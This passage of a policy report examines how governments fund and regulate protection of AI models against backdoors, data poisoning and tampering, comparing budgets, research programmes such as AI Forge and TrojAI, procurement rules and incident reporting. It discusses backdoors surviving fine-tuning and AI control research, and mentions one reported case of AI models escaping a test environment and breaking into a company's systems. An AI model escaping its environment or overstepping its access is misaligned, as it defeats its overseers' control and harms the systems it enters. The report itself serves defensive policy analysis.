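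*AI Security Priorities*, of which Nevo is also a senior author, gives five years as the minimum time to reach SL5. The two timescales are compatible if the sprint produces tools and pilot sites rather than full-scale facilities. But if a government stopped there and later decided it needed SL5, it could still be years away.

### Research programmes and information sharing

Banerjee and Aarne want US research agencies to hire three programme managers. One would work on detecting subversion, another on securing the infrastructure that trains and runs models, and the third on AI control, which limits the harm a compromised model can do. They suggest an office in the San Francisco area and part-time posts of one or two days a week, since many leading researchers won't leave their jobs. They give no budget for any of their proposals. Crovitz and colleagues suggest about $50 million a year for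 similar research and for methods of understanding how models work internally.

Supporters of more detection research disagree about what TrojAI achieved. Banerjee and Aarne call it a success to build on. Miyazono thinks it tackled the right problem, but on too small a scale and without working closely enough with frontier developers. TrojAI's results partly support both views, but its difficulty with large models was partly scientific, so a bigger budget might not solve it.

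Sharing information is easier to justify, because developers collect many of the same web pages and the first to notice a poisoning campaign could warn the rest. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where companies would report incidents and agencies would share what they know about attackers. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, not for the companies that develop it. Banerjee and Aarne, like Crovitz and colleagues, also want the government to make clear that sharing such warnings does not break competition law.

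### The case for different priorities

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Kertai wants Congress to create a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and fix weaknesses in critical or widely used systems. He argues that US policy has concentrated on securing AI systems and done too little about criminals and hostile states using AI to attack other systems. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that found a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD.

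Kertai is right that this threat is better documented than model tampering. His claim that policy has favoured "securing AI systems" is less well supported, because he lists institutions and reports but does not compare budgets. Securing AI systems also covers far more than integrity, so policy could have favoured it, as he says, and still neglected tampering, as Banerjee and Aarne say.

Some of the money he proposes would go to fixing software flaws. This would also protect models from intruders, by making a developer's network harder to break into, but not from poisoned web pages.

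### Where the proposals agree

The table compares the main recommendations. "Partly" means that a source proposes something narrower or mentions the idea only as part of another measure.

| Investment | Gekker and colleagues | Banerjee and Aarne | Miyazono | Nevo | Crovitz and colleagues | Kertai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government red teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information sharing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
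| Security standards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Research on detecting tampering | Not in either top ten | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Highly secure data centres | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Deterrence strategy | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stated cost | None | None | $250 million pilot | Tens of billions for data centres | About $50 million a year for research | $500 million once |

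The experts ranked a deterrence strategy as most important, but none of the other proposals include one. Red teams and information sharing have much broader support, including some from Kertai, who disagrees with the others about priorities. The stated costs can't be added up or compared because they cover different things over different periods.

The agreement also counts for less than it would among six independent documents. Nevo helped to write two of them. Banerjee and Aarne thank Miyazono for his feedback, and Crovitz and colleagues cite both of them. All six documents focus on the United States. A smaller country that buys its models from abroad would need a different list, because it is unlikely to deter a major power alone and may have no frontier developer to test.

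Even a large and independent panel could not say how likely an attack is or how much a given project would reduce the risk. Ranking projects individually also hides how they depend on each other. An audit needs a standard to check against, and deterring tampering requires a way to detect it, so the top-ranked projects may achieve little without lower-ranked ones. Governments could learn more by asking a second panel, with no stake in selling security services, how it would divide a fixed budget. In the meantime, Gekker and colleagues could publish the other 48 scores, which would show whether their experts rated backdoor detection low or never considered it.

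## What governments spend on AI security

No government appears to publish a figure for what it spends on protecting AI models from tampering. Budgets list institutes and research programmes, most of which do several jobs. A tester at CAISI might spend one month checking whether a model can help somebody build a weapon and the next checking whether it repeats Chinese propaganda, and neither job would reveal a backdoor. The published sums are therefore upper limits on what these bodies spend on integrity, which is probably much less.

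### CAISI's money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For 2027, the Trump administration has requested $27 million, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides into an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million as part of the increase.

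Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models' abilities, vulnerabilities and any threat they pose to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. "Vulnerabilities" could include backdoors, but the description of the work doesn't mention backdoors, data poisoning or provenance. The money would create 34 posts, including ten for scientists who research or evaluate AI and two for specialists in offensive hacking. The scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, well below what frontier developers pay, so the centre may struggle to fill the posts even if Congress provides the money.

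Congress hasn't yet settled the amount. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft of the spending bill on 12 November. In June the House science committee approved a separate bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the centre needs.

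More funding may not give the public more information. NIST proposes to judge the funding increase by the number of evaluation reports CAISI publishes, which would rise from four to eight in 2027 and from five to twelve by 2029. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without access to the test results, agencies can't use them to choose a model. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.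 Supporters of closer ties to the president hope they will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

AI is the only research area for which NIST requested an increase. Its wider AI programme, which includes CAISI, would grow from $56 million and 93 posts to $73 million and 127 posts, while its cybersecurity and privacy work would shrink from $88 million to $85 million. Some of the cybersecurity and privacy spending probably helps to protect models too, although it isn't meant specifically for model integrity.

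### TrojAI and AI Forge

There seems to be no published total for what the intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme cost, although it should be the easiest case to price because it spent its whole budget on the problem of tampering. US intelligence agencies generally disclose their spending only as a combined sum, without breaking out individual programmes. Nobody outside government can therefore check Miyazono's view that TrojAI was too small, or compare its cost with what it achieved.

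AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI, now covers some of the problems that TrojAI left unsolved. It will give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, divides the work into three areas. Interpretability means making a model's decisions understandable to the people who rely on it. AI control means keeping a model's behaviour within what its operators intended. Adversarial robustness means making a model work properly under attack. Each area contains five research challenges, and three of the fifteen deal directly with integrity.

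One of these is provenance. DARPA wants a verifiable record that covers an AI system from training to deployment, so that a commander can find out exactly what is running, what has changed since the last version and which parts another AI wrote. The last question is the newest, because existing methods mostly assume that people produce the code and data. AI agents now write software, generate training text and fine-tune other models, and one agent's mistake can spread through everything built on its work. The guide suggests signed files, secure registries, training that others can reproduce, and "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions of a model. Diff testing could be especially useful to a customer because it might show that an update had changed a model's behaviour even when the supplier's signature was valid, although, like any black-box test, it could miss a backdoor.

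In its challenge on training data, DARPA assumes that probably nobody can guarantee clean data for models trained on text from across the internet, so it asks for ways to tolerate some poisoned data. Researchers might develop a training method that provably limits how much any suspect batch of data can influence the model, or behavioural tests that detect a backdoor when nobody can find the documents that caused it. Another challenge concerns models that keep learning while in use. An enemy could gradually poison such a model through the data it receives in the field, so DARPA wants methods that remove the effects of the poisoned data without retraining the whole model.

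These are sensible priorities, given the experiments on poisoning and the failures of detection. The guide gives no budget for the programme or any of its challenges, so it is unclear how much they will receive. The three integrity challenges would get a fifth of the money if DARPA divided it equally, but nothing suggests that DARPA will do so. Some of the other research would also help, such as work on isolating agents that may be untrustworthy.

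DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private industry leaves some national security needs "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff. It gives no spending figures to support this. The argument is convincing for needs such as military certification, which few other customers want. It is weaker for data poisoning, which could hurt a bank as badly as an army. Companies also already do some of this research, as Anthropic did when it helped to run the 250-document experiment. A better explanation for the underfunding is that customers can't tell whether a model is sound.

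*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a broader version of DARPA's case. It argues that competition pushes companies towards more capable models, and that research on making models reliable is so hard that even willing companies make slow progress. ARI wants Congress to pay for this research as it paid for the Human Genome Project. The paper's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Nobody had tampered with those models, so the incident supports spending on AI control but provides little evidence about whether industry neglects integrity.

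### The AI Action Plan and its information-sharing centre

AI Forge carries out one recommendation of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan includes several other security measures but no funding, which only Congress can provide. It calls for CAISI to assess rival countries' models, including for backdoors, and for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Department of Homeland Security would also advise companies on fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

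Progress has been uneven. The data centre work has reached the draft stage, but CAISI's published tests of Chinese models apparently do not include a search for hidden triggers.

The plan also called for a centre where companies and agencies could share information about threats to AI. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that it has opened. In February Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called it "a pre-decisional memo right now" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating groups that companies already run, which is a reasonable concern but doesn't explain why the decision has taken so long.

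Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a similar-sounding government group, announced in July, through which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that advanced models have found. Fixing those flaws protects hospitals and power networks from attackers who use AI. The group doesn't give developers a way to warn each other that somebody is planting poisoned documents, although the same companies could presumably use it for that if the government extended its remit.

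CISA, the obvious agency to host the planned centre, has lost influence and staff. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of the new task force. MeriTalk reports that CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 and that the administration proposed cutting its budget by $707 million for 2027. The proposed cut is about 70 times CAISI's annual budget. Most of that money pays for general cyber defence rather than model integrity, but an understaffed agency is less likely to take on a new centre. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force was still discussing in mid-November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was close to expiring.

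### Britain, the European Union and smaller states

Britain spends much more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on CAISI, the American equivalent. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies around $80 million a year. This roughly matches the budget of £66 million a year listed on the institute's website. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it has more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 it also started a fund for research on alignment and control, with an initial £15 million.

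The British institute has done some work on integrity and played a leading part in the 250-document experiment. But it also studies biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the safeguards on commercial models, and it doesn't publish a budget for each. Its larger total shows that a medium-sized country can afford a serious testing body, but doesn't establish that Britain spends eight times as much as the United States on preventing tampering. American defence and intelligence agencies may also be doing such work in secret.

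In the European Union, the main body is the European Commission's AI Office, which has more than 125 staff. Many of them write policy, enforce the AI Act or promote the use of AI. A clearer figure comes from a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Its subjects include chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Tampering has no category of its own, though a contractor studying loss of control might come across a secret loyalty.

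Smaller states have set up institutes too. Canada announced one in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, not far below CAISI's current budget. Australia allotted A$29.9 million to its institute in late 2025. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million to work on subjects such as privacy technology.

| Body or programme | Published funding | Main work | Share for model integrity |
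|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Testing models | Not published |
| TrojAI, US | No total found in public budgets | Detecting backdoors | All of it |
| AI Forge, US | No budget in its guide | University research | Not published; 3 of 15 challenges |
| AI Security Institute, UK | About £66 million a year | Testing and safety research | Not published |
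| AI Office tender, EU | About €9 million | Assessing severe risks | No separate category |
| AI Safety Institute, Canada | C$50 million over five years | Safety research | Not published |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | A$29.9 million | Testing and advice | Not published |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | S$50 million | Trust and safety research | Not published |

Governments could fix much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker by asking each institute to report how many staff work on poisoning, backdoors and provenance. NIST already reports its AI and cybersecurity posts this way. The counts would never be exact, because a backdoor researcher may also work on ordinary safety questions.

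### Compared with what governments buy and developers build

CAISI's annual budget of $10 million is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the $4.3 billion potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts in August 2023. The comparison is rough because the contracts may run for several years and the department may never spend the full amount. The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with frontier developers are together worth up to $800 million, or 80 times CAISI's budget.

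Civilian purchase prices are a poor basis for setting integrity budgets because developers have charged agencies almost nothing. Under the 2025 agreements with the General Services Administration, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1 for a year's use, and Google charged 47 cents. A rule that reserved, say, 5 per cent of the purchase price for integrity checks would have raised a few cents per agency. Integrity budgets should instead depend on what a model can do and how many officials rely on it.

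Spending on the adoption of AI is far larger. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a single pledge equal to 500 years of CAISI's current funding. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), or about $28,600 for every dollar that Congress gave CAISI for the following year. That figure measures the money investors put into companies. The companies' own spending on buildings and chips is also far larger than CAISI's budget. In early 2026 Amazon, which both develops models and runs data centres for other developers, expected to make about $200 billion of capital investments that year, a rate equal to CAISI's annual budget in under half an hour.

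These ratios don't prove that governments spend too little. Chips and buildings are expensive, while testing a finished model mainly requires skilled people and some rented computing. Developers also pay for security themselves, though they don't publish how much they spend on integrity. It would be reasonable to leave most of the cost with them.

Attackers can spend as much on a single SL4 operation, on RAND's scale, as CAISI receives in a year. CAISI doesn't have to match their spending, because its job is testing, not defending developers' networks. But Miyazono's proposed pilot would cost 25 times CAISI's annual budget. At its present size, the centre could run a few careful evaluations for hidden behaviour each year, but it could not evaluate every important model and update while keeping up its other work.

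### Would a national model buy integrity?

Some governments would prefer to avoid the problem by building their own models. Their interest grew after 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

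That was a failure of availability, and a supplier that never cuts off access could still deliver a tampered model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue for more national control mainly to secure access, so governments that want that control to protect model integrity need a separate argument.

There is a security argument for a state training its own model from scratch. The state can choose the data, vet the staff and keep the full training records, and its inspectors can examine the weights instead of relying on a supplier's promise. Training the model domestically also removes one possible attacker, since a foreign government can't order a domestic laboratory to slant its model's answers.

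Switzerland has produced the fullest example of this so far. In September 2025, two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, so researchers anywhere can search the data for poisoned documents, which they cannot do with a commercial model. But attackers can also study the data filters, which Banerjee and Aarne would keep secret. Nobody has measured whether outside inspection helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

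The computing for the largest Apertus model would cost about $5 million at the rates used earlier for retraining. The full cost would be higher, because hardware usually runs more slowly than assumed and the figure leaves out staff and failed experiments, but many states could still afford it.

Most states could not afford to keep developing frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 each year. If a frontier training run costs $2.5 billion today, as in the earlier example, one three years from now would cost between $20 billion and $107 billion at those rates. Growth may well slow before then, but few states could pay even $20 billion for one model and then do it again when that model became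 outdated.

A weaker model can also undermine the integrity it was meant to provide. Officials who find the national model inadequate may paste their documents into a better commercial one, over which their agency has no control. Woodward and Rogoyski compare national models with Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built to avoid depending on America's GPS. The comparison explains why allies might pay for a duplicate, but Galileo is about as accurate as GPS, while a national model may give noticeably worse answers than a commercial one.

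National ownership of a model doesn't remove the risk of corrupted training data. A state laboratory that trains on the public web collects many of the same pages as other developers, probably with fewer people to filter them. It may also have less experience than a large developer in keeping out foreign intelligence services. National ownership also makes it easier for a government to corrupt its own model, because there is no private supplier to refuse. Independent inspectors and published records would reduce that danger, but a government intent on corrupting its model would have good reasons not to allow them.

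A "national" model can also be partly foreign. Singapore set aside S$70 million in 2023 for language models suited to South-East Asia, but in November 2025 the programme released a version built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. South Korea was stricter. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from a competition to build a national model because the company had reused a component of Qwen. Building on a foreign model is much cheaper and often gives better results, but a backdoor in the original could survive, as backdoors did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

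Most states would get more integrity for their money by running a model built by someone else on their own machines, which Woodward and Rogoyski call sovereignty at the level of inference. With a fixed copy, the state could check the hash every day, control the system prompt and decide what the model may do without permission. A foreign order couldn't switch off an open-weight model that the state had already downloaded. The state would still need to test the model for earlier tampering, preferably in its own language, and could share the cost of testing with its neighbours.

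Training from scratch makes most sense for narrow and dangerous jobs. A defence ministry that needs to recognise ships in radar images doesn't need a general-purpose model. It can train a small one on images it collected itself, use no data from the public web, and keep records of every stage. TrojAI's detectors also worked best on models of roughly this kind, so the ministry would have a better chance of catching an insider who tampered with the model.

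## Standards, procurement and legal duties that make developers invest

A government can get developers to pay for some model protection by legally requiring it or by refusing to buy from developers that don't provide it. Mitch and colleagues studied how both approaches have worked in other American industries and used the results to design four options for AI.

### Security rules in other industries

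Mitch and colleagues count seven sets of rules, although their list has eight entries. The rules cover nuclear power stations, high-risk chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, sensitive defence data held by contractors, and cloud services sold to federal agencies. They were chosen partly for variety, and include compulsory and voluntary rules, protections for data and for buildings, and a scheme that the payment card industry runs itself. All apply mainly to private organisations in the United States.

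In these cases, a working regime had four elements: an organisation with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, checks that companies met them, and the power to impose consequences on those that did not. Compliance suffered where any of these was weak.

The Pentagon at first let defence contractors attest to their own compliance with the rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of known software flaws and weak protection of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves. These findings are a reason to distrust self-certification for AI, including the kind that the draft SL5 standard allows for secure buildings.

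Outside checks also fail if the assessors' tools don't work. Independent researchers tested the scanners that assessors use to certify companies handling payment cards, and some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws could still be certified. A certificate that a model contains no backdoor would be even less reliable today, because assessors have no dependable detector for large models.

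Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive standards, which tell a company what to do, from outcome-based ones, which set a goal and let the company choose the method. Chemical plants have 18 outcome-based standards, such as deterring theft, which suit sites that differ in size and layout. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest a standard that requires developers to prevent sophisticated states from stealing or tampering with a model's weights. An inspector could not confirm that a developer had met this standard, but could confirm that the developer signs its checkpoints, records its data sources and requires two people to approve changes. At least until detection improves, integrity rules will probably have to be more prescriptive than the rules for chemical plants.

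Comparisons of this kind are good at showing how regimes fail, but they can't show which regime gives the best security, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, because companies publish too little about their security performance. The study compares compliance rather than losses before and after each set of rules, so it does not test whether early spending made later incidents cheaper. Some features of the regimes may be political compromises rather than good design. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry, but few worked for an AI developer at the time.

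AI has far fewer frontier developers than these industries have firms, which helps a regulator. The US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the regulator had only 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. An AI regulator with 60 investigators could assign several to each frontier developer.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues rate their four options as follows. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

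| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

Mandatory standards would require a new law. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator that could inspect developers, fine them and suspend their training runs. The rules would be stricter for models trained with more calculations. Above 10²⁶ calculations, a developer would need a plan for resisting hostile states and would undergo regular audits and simulated government attacks. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would face yearly audits. Below 10²³, it would register the model and certify its own compliance with basic rules.

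The computing power used to train a model is a reasonable guide to what it can do, but a poor one to how easily someone can tamper with it. Fine-tuning a model for three hours on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second takes about 10¹⁹ calculations, one ten-thousandth of the middle threshold. AISLE's experiment with malicious Linux code was roughly that scale. If the regulator counted only the fine-tuning, a contractor that altered an open model for an agency would be in the tier that relies on self-certification.

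The suggested fines may also be too small. A critical violation, such as a systemic security failure, would cost $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed it. At that rate, a fine would take about six weeks to exceed $216 million, the best level of annual security spending in the earlier invented example. Mitch and colleagues would also cap fines at a share of annual revenue, for instance 2 per cent, or $100 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. The power to stop a training run would probably worry a large developer more than the fines.

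The second option, authorisation for federal use, comes closest to what a government needs as a customer. It would extend FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US agencies, to the developers of models that run on those services. Developers can currently offer agencies a model through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the internal systems where they build it. The approval therefore covers the model's delivery much better than its creation, when poisoning and model swaps happen.

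Under the proposal, the protection required would depend on how an agency intends to use the model. An independent assessor would test the developer, which would have to report incidents and be reassessed after major changes to the model. The White House budget office could set this up through guidance and purchasing rules, without a new law. But the highest level, for secret and top-secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. Gekker and colleagues expect developers to need at least five years to reach SL5, so until then the government would have to grant exceptions or stop using frontier models for classified work.

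Slow approvals could undermine the scheme too. FedRAMP has struggled to process applications from a growing number of cloud companies, and some agencies have responded by using unauthorised services. The threat of losing government business is also weaker when agencies pay $1 for a year's use of a model, though developers with large defence contracts have more to lose.

Industry certification would put a consortium of developers in charge of standards, audits and a public register. Developers know their own systems and could update the rules faster than a legislature. But the electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. A later review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still didn't fully cover recognised best practice.

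Under voluntary cooperation, each developer would choose its own protections, and the government would help to write standards, share intelligence, simulate attacks and vet staff. Much of this help would also be useful under the other options. Even with a law in place, for example, a company would still need an agency willing to share intelligence about who is trying to bribe its engineers. Cooperation alone would do little about a developer that saw no commercial reason to take part.

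A government could combine these options by first requiring authorisation for the models it uses in sensitive work, which is the quickest step, while Congress considers mandatory rules for developers whose models could harm people outside government. Authorisation would not protect a bank or hospital that uses a different model, or a differently secured version of the same one.

### NIST's control overlays

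NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US agencies use for their computer systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a planned series for AI that covers integrity as well as confidentiality and availability. The title changed on 20 October, after an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

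The series is running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft in early fiscal 2026, but in January it released an outline that moved the date to the quarter ending in June (NIST, 2026). On 20 October the project page still listed only the outline. The final versions should follow in 2027 if NIST has the resources.

The integrity controls under consideration in the outline include checks for unauthorised changes to software and data, records of where components came from, and proof that they are authentic. But the first overlay covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Language models come next, followed by a volume for developers and one for agents. The outline also assumes that a security failure would do moderate harm, so an agency using AI for military targeting would need more protection.

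NIST does not require any organisation to use the overlays. They could still become important if purchasing rules refer to them, as US defence rules probably will.

### British and European rules

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them. Where developers train on public data, it asks them to record where and when they obtained each item, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Both measures are among the cheapest protections available, and a government department could require them in its next contract.

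ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard makes it easier for buyers in different countries to ask for the same thing, but it does not create a legal duty. EN 304 223 is also separate from the standards the European Commission requested to support the EU AI Act, so following it does not necessarily meet the Act's requirements.

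Article 15 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, to make them resilient to attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protections must address the poisoning of training data and of ready-made components, such as a model that the supplier builds on. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which a foreign state may have the strongest motive to tamper with.

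Most high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A proposal cannot change the date by itself, so suppliers need to follow the amended law as published in the EU's *Official Journal*.

For most of the listed uses, suppliers assess their own compliance, though national authorities can investigate them. The American experience with defence contractors suggests self-assessment will miss many failures to comply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

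### US defence procurement

The most relevant American law is Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires that must cover data poisoning, insider threats and tampering. The definition of a covered system includes the weights, training data, source code and the software that evaluates the model. The Pentagon must write the framework into its contracts with companies that develop, run, store or host AI for it.

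The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing scheme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme was created in response to the failures of self-attestation, so it gives the Pentagon a way to introduce outside checks.

The law sets no deadline for any of this, though the Pentagon had to report to Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the certification scheme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI requirements would arrive in about 2031.

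Neighbouring sections of the act should produce results sooner. Section 1512 requires a Pentagon-wide AI security policy within 180 days, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Pentagon was also required to give Congress a review of its current practices, their gaps and any extra powers or money it needed by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). Section 1533 sets up a team to create a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses. The standard's effect on model integrity will depend on whether the assessments include searches for hidden behaviour.

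Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer and certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban excludes some suppliers that a hostile government could pressure. It does not address American models trained on poisoned web pages, so the Pentagon still needs to check how suppliers build their models.

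### The June 2026 order on access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

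The order therefore mainly addresses what a model can do in an attacker's hands, not whether an attacker has altered it. A model with modest hacking ability and a serious backdoor might not qualify for review. Early access could help protect model integrity if the government used some of the 30 days to look for hidden behaviour, but the order does not provide for that, and a month is a short time for a search that has no reliable method.

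The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models. Some observers think the government has created one anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The best evidence is that, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models. Developers that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

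The framework is arguably not licensing, because the export order rested on a separate legal power and no general rule requires developers to get permission before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that the review could miss models if developers decline to take part. Calling the framework licensing and calling it voluntary can both be accurate, since it may be voluntary in law but hard to refuse in practice.

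The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers check for tampering, and developers have no published integrity standard to prepare for. A formal licensing law would at least have public criteria, and probably a right of appeal.

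The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Does it cover integrity? | Whom does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Yes, in outline | Nobody | Nobody, unless another rule or a contract requires it |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Yes, including hashes and data sources | Nobody | The company itself or its customers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, including poisoned data and models | Suppliers of high-risk systems outside defence | Mostly the supplier; national authorities can investigate |
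| US defence act, Section 1513 | Yes, including poisoning and tampering | Defence contractors, once the Pentagon changes its contract rules | Not settled; probably assessors under the existing certification scheme |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not directly | Nobody, in law | The National Security Agency and others, for hacking ability |

Integrity is no longer missing from official texts, but nearly all the rules that cover it are voluntary, unfinished or dependent on self-assessment.

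### A duty to report incidents

Under the mandatory option that Mitch and colleagues describe, developers would have 72 hours after discovering a significant security incident, such as unauthorised access, data theft or the compromise of a critical system, to report it to the regulator. Every three months they would also report less serious events, such as failed intrusions and unexplained anomalies. The regulator would publish an annual summary of common weaknesses without naming the developers.

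Reports would make the public record much more complete. But the proposal's examples fit break-ins better than poisoning, which may involve no unauthorised access. A better definition would cover any evidence that someone deliberately altered a model, its training data or its instructions, even if the change did no harm.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of essential services. A developer that found a backdoor before anybody used it might have nothing to report, even though a warning would help other developers and customers most at that point.

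A reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for tampering, since a company that never looks will have nothing to disclose. Regulators could counter this by requiring regular tests and treating prompt disclosure leniently. Mitch and colleagues also propose protecting employees who report violations confidentially, which would help when senior managers want to keep a discovery quiet. None of these measures would shorten the time a well-hidden backdoor operates before anyone notices it, which might be months, because the 72-hour reporting deadline starts only on discovery.

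### Objections from industry

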